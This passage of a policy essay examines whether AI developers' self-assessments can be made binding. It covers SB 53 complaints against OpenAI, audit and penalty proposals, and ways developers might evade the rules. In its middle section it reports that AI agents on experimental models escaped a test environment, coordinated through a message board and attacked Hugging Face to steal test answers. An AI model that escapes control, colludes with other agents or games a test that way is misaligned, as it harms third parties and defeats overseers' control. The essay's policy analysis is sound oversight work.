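The Midas Project has accused OpenAI several times of breaking SB 53. The first accusation arose from the dispute described earlier over misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released before publishing the separate legal framework.

Before SB 53, this would have been a dispute about a broken promise, but now a company that doesn't follow its framework may also be breaking the law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process". It also said it had used the safety report released with the model to try to clarify the Preparedness Framework's ambiguous wording.

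That is an unsatisfactory way to settle an ambiguity. If a company can wait until its rule becomes inconvenient to explain what the rule meant, outsiders will struggle to show that the company has ever broken it. However, OpenAI did state its interpretation publicly, which would help it argue that it acted in good faith.

The second set of accusations concerns the May 2026 framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no risk tiers and had no sections for the framework's four categories. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argues that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow them.

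OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under that older framework and published the results.

The wording of the new framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but it does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every category. However, SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the legal framework. It is hard to see why the public summary should leave out any tiers OpenAI assigned to these models, and if it assigned none, it would need to explain why doing so was inappropriate or impracticable three times in a row.

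The omission matters least for cyberattacks, because readers can probably work out the missing tier. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" in this category under the Preparedness Framework, and that level is defined in much the same way as Tier 3 in the new framework.

They can't do the same for loss of control, because the older framework has no equivalent rating. OpenAI published relevant evidence in the GPT-6 Astra card's section on monitoring, but it didn't say whether it thought the model was closer to Tier 2 or Tier 3. In Tier 2, a model can match an expert on long, complex tasks and evade a variety of tests. In Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control.

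If a court agreed with the Midas Project and treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. It could be higher if each missing category counted as a separate violation.

### An attack the reporting rules missed

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

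California's reporting rules appear not to have covered the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, for example, but the attack apparently hurt nobody. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thought it far from clear whether the attack triggered any of the state laws.

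The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the law's narrow scope. In Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), Wiener argues that the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

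California did not need an incident report to investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta also said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

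In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

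The cover page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But the complaint's introduction concerns the attacks and OpenAI's statements about its safeguards, not the risk tiers missing from its system cards.

The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI's published reports did not have to include. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still accuses OpenAI of obstruction. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted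 copies of a few dozen messages.

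## What would make self-assessment binding?

A self-assessment is binding if the company faces a consequence it cannot waive when the document is missing, late or false. Anthropic's risk reports mostly fail this test, because Anthropic wrote the rules for them and can change those rules. California's SB 53 comes closer, since the attorney general decides whether to seek a penalty, but each company still writes most of the rules it must follow.

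Governments and customers could attach consequences in at least seven ways.

| Measure | Failure it repairs | Who can impose it | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contents and a due date | Reports never started, partly blank or late | Legislators, regulators | Staff time | Fairly strong, from British algorithm records and drug trials |
| No release until the report is out | Late or withheld reports | Regulators | Delayed launches | Good in medicine, little from AI |
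| A named executive who signs | Work that nobody takes charge of | Legislators, company boards | Very little | Weak |
| Penalties scaled to revenue | Reports that cost more to publish than to withhold | Legislators | Enforcement staff and court cases | Almost untested for AI |
| External verification | False or selective reports | Legislators, buyers | About $300,000 to several million dollars | Useful cases, no controlled comparison |
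| Legal protection for candid reports | Withheld or softened results | Legislators | Victims may find it harder to sue | Mostly theory |
| Conditions set by buyers, insurers or hosting platforms | Any of these, if the developer needs them | Governments, businesses, websites | Fewer suppliers, higher prices | Thin |

### Deadlines and release conditions

If a report has a due date and a fixed list of contents, anyone can see when it is late or missing a section. British public bodies published far more algorithm records after the government made them compulsory. But developers can still leave required sections blank, as drug companies did when they registered trials without naming the main outcome. A good rule would make developers write "not tested", with a reason, wherever they have no result.

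If a rule sets only a due date, a company can still launch without its report and accept the penalty. A stronger rule would let a regulator hold back the model's release. In medicine, sponsors reported trial results most reliably when they needed the FDA to approve a drug.

Whether such a rule works depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time, and a developer could benefit from a backlog.

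A simpler condition is that the developer has published a complete report. An official could probably check that in a day, without judging whether the model is safe. Stricter conditions might delay or block public access to new models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes released models late there, or not at all, although regulation may not be the only reason.

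### Signatures and penalties

An executive who has to sign a report has a reason to give staff the time to finish it. That could help where the engineer and the product manager are each waiting for the other. Signing takes little effort, but there is little evidence that a signature works on its own. Chief executives signed the chemical industry's Responsible Care self-assessments, with no visible effect on pollution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign. But auditors' business depends on their reputation for accuracy, so the result may not carry over to executives. A signature would probably matter more if the signatory were personally liable for a false report.

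A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of being penalised × size of penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $30 million by launching three weeks before its report is ready. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would not deter the company even if it were certain to be fined. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million, would deter it if the chance of paying were above 5%.

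The formula also shows why large penalties can fail. The FDA has never fined anyone over missing trial results, so sponsors could reasonably treat the chance of a fine as zero. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, warns that without outside verification California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. Penalties based on revenue also have little effect on a developer with no revenue. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as a developer that does not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing its systems. The EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million partly addresses this problem.

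### Legal protection and pressure from customers

Legal protection is meant for a company that has finished an honest report and fears that a plaintiff's lawyer would use it against the company. Brundage and colleagues focus more on protecting auditors. Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, and may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" for auditors and researchers who test in good faith and follow set practices, such as handling sensitive information properly.

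They are wary of shielding developers from liability. They think a shield is easiest to justify for deliberate misuse by customers that best practices could not have prevented, and that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. A narrower option would be to stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm. That would make candour less risky for the company, but it would also deprive people with genuine claims of useful evidence.

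Customers can act without a new law. Governments could require an audit before buying AI for hospitals or the military, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. California already requires companies seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Insurers could charge businesses more for using an unaudited model, and some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from coverage altogether. But insurance suits ordinary business losses better than catastrophes that nobody can price, and some developers sell nothing to governments.

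Hosting platforms could put pressure on uploaders whom no regulator has time to pursue. Hugging Face, for example, could leave models without a completed risk section out of its search results. It would have to check the content of these sections, since most risk headings have nothing substantive under them and uploaders might paste in generated text. There is no good evidence yet on how uploaders would respond.

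### How outside reviews work now

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what external verification involves. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions. It did something similar for the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. METR published reviews of both the original report and a revised version, with an appendix on the process and on how the two reviews differed, so readers can see how its view changed after the revision. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the sabotage risk.

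In May, METR was more critical of Anthropic's section on automated research, which relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Readers of a certificate marked only "pass" would not have learned that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but its report had not provided enough evidence for it.

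Reviews like these test a company's own argument. METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which it made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

External review depends on the companies' consent. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. METR reviewed two sections anyway. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent in working with outside assessors, so voluntary review may miss the companies that most need it.

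### What an audit could detect

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that wants audits to become universal. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper Brundage led, proposes auditing a whole company, including its security, release decisions and the models it uses only internally, and defines four levels of assurance.

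| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Mostly direct evidence gathered over months | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
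| 4 | Technical proof that holds even if the company cheats | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

A level 2 auditor could have checked whether Google ran extra tests on its updated Deep Think mode. The auditor would also confirm that the model people use is the one the company tested. None of the developers scored in *Silent Updates* let outsiders do this. But the audit might have missed OpenAI's loss of control over its agents if that happened in a system outside the sample.

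Auditors may need versions of a model without safeguards, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and interviews with staff, but companies worry that trade secrets will leak. Firms planning a merger face the same problem and use "clean teams", people who see the confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could also work at the company's offices or on monitored computers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion. The auditor would then treat silence as a bad sign, which Grossman's theory assumes readers do but ordinary readers often don't.

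### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Philanthropy and AI companies currently fund assessors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and so does an unpaid reviewer who wants access to the next model. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues favour research into these options but do not choose one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

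Other professions limit how much an audit firm can earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its fees. This limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are only about five frontier laboratories, by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. A firm that audited all five for equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each, and it would need at least seven equal clients to fall below 15%. The institute suggests that with so few laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

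Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a compromise. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve it. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete on cost and technical skill, and the government can discipline those that fail. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time.)

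The danger is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. University of Toronto's *What are regulatory markets* cites British legal services and private certifiers of medical devices as successes, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against leaving regulators without proper oversight. Hadfield and Clark's proposal therefore still needs officials who understand AI well enough to recognise a bad audit, though it may need fewer of them.

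California adopted part of this idea in September 2026. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, but Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance* describes an early version that offered companies legal protection in return for certification. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

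### Objections to binding rules

Many practitioners already fear that responsible AI procedures are becoming box-ticking, and compulsory ones could be worse. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies will optimise for the checklist if audit standards are too rigid and look for a lenient auditor if they are too loose. They propose setting fixed goals, letting auditors choose the methods, and creating a body to inspect the auditors. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. For AI, such a body could have a second auditor repeat some audits to see whether the conclusions match.

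Companies may also promise less once their promises are binding, as Anthropic and OpenAI may have done in their legal frameworks. An audit can't make up for weak rules, so Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the minimum standards. In American accounting, a non-profit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The same arrangement for AI would stop companies from weakening the binding document. It could not stop them from cutting voluntary promises that go beyond the minimum, so the minimum itself would have to be strong.

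According to Gallagher, AI policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to identify the best rules yet. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to California's audit laws on similar grounds, and Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argues that such laws become outdated almost immediately.

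There is evidence for this view. Early rules identified frontier models by the computing power used in pretraining, but developers now get more of their improvements from later training and from letting models compute for longer on each question. Gallagher replies that policymakers may be the wrong people to write technical standards, but so are the companies subject to them. The objection also applies much more to technical thresholds than to due dates or rules on access. A requirement to publish all planned tests doesn't become obsolete when the tests change. Ball also doesn't seem to oppose audits in general, having contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, although not all of its contributors endorsed every claim.

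*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report from November 2026, proposes that governments respond to this uncertainty by using laws like SB 53 to collect and check companies' evidence, so that officials can write better rules later. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

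The argument is persuasive only if the checking happens. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's reporting rules, and the state's register of auditors may not exist until 2029. Independent experts are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and note that many experts own shares in AI companies. Two people who worked on the Carnegie report, including Ball as an adviser, have since joined OpenAI or Anthropic.

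The cost to small developers depends mainly on which firms the law covers. A $1 million audit would take 0.005% of annual revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 0.2% from one earning $500 million, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin. It would take 20% from a start-up earning $5 million, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might give up on launching a product. Exempting small firms is reasonable, but a small firm can build a specialised model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology. A law could require such a firm to publish a short report instead of paying for a full audit.

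### One release under three rules

Suppose a law specifies what a report must contain, bans a model's release until its report is public, and requires a level 2 audit. A developer plans to release a model on 1 June.

Suppose that on 1 March a developer registers the tests it will run and the model version it will test. One test measures how often the model's filters fail to block requests for help with biological weapons. It uses 1,000 requests, including 100 that experts wrote to be especially hard to catch. The filters miss eight of the expert requests and two of the other 900. The developer's draft report gives a failure rate of 1% (10 ÷ 1,000). An auditor assigned by the regulator repeats the test and adds that the rate for expert requests is 8%.

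On 1 June an official confirms that the report covers every registered test and includes the auditor's statement, and the developer releases the model. Under a voluntary system, the developer could have published only the 1% figure, waited until late June to publish, or published nothing. But these rules require an honest report without setting a maximum failure rate, so the developer can still release a model whose filters miss 8% of expert requests.

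The developer also has several ways to avoid the rules.

| Evasion | Why it works | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a much stronger mode in August and call it the same model | The ban covers only new models | Require a new report when test scores rise by a set amount |
| Give the model to selected customers in April "for evaluation" | The law exempts evaluation | Limit the exemption to unpaid testers |
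| Use the model only inside the company | There is no release to hold back | Require regular reports on internal models |
| Register easy tests | The report will still be complete | Let the auditor add tests |
| Answer the auditor slowly | The law allows release if the audit runs late | Stop the clock while the auditor waits |

Internal use may be the most serious gap, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

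A developer willing to lie would be harder to stop. It could run the biological test on a second copy of the model, get a much worse result, and store that result where the auditor never looks. A level 2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying employees who report such omissions. They also propose tracking a company's computing power so that an undisclosed training run would be detected, but a single hidden test might use too little to notice.
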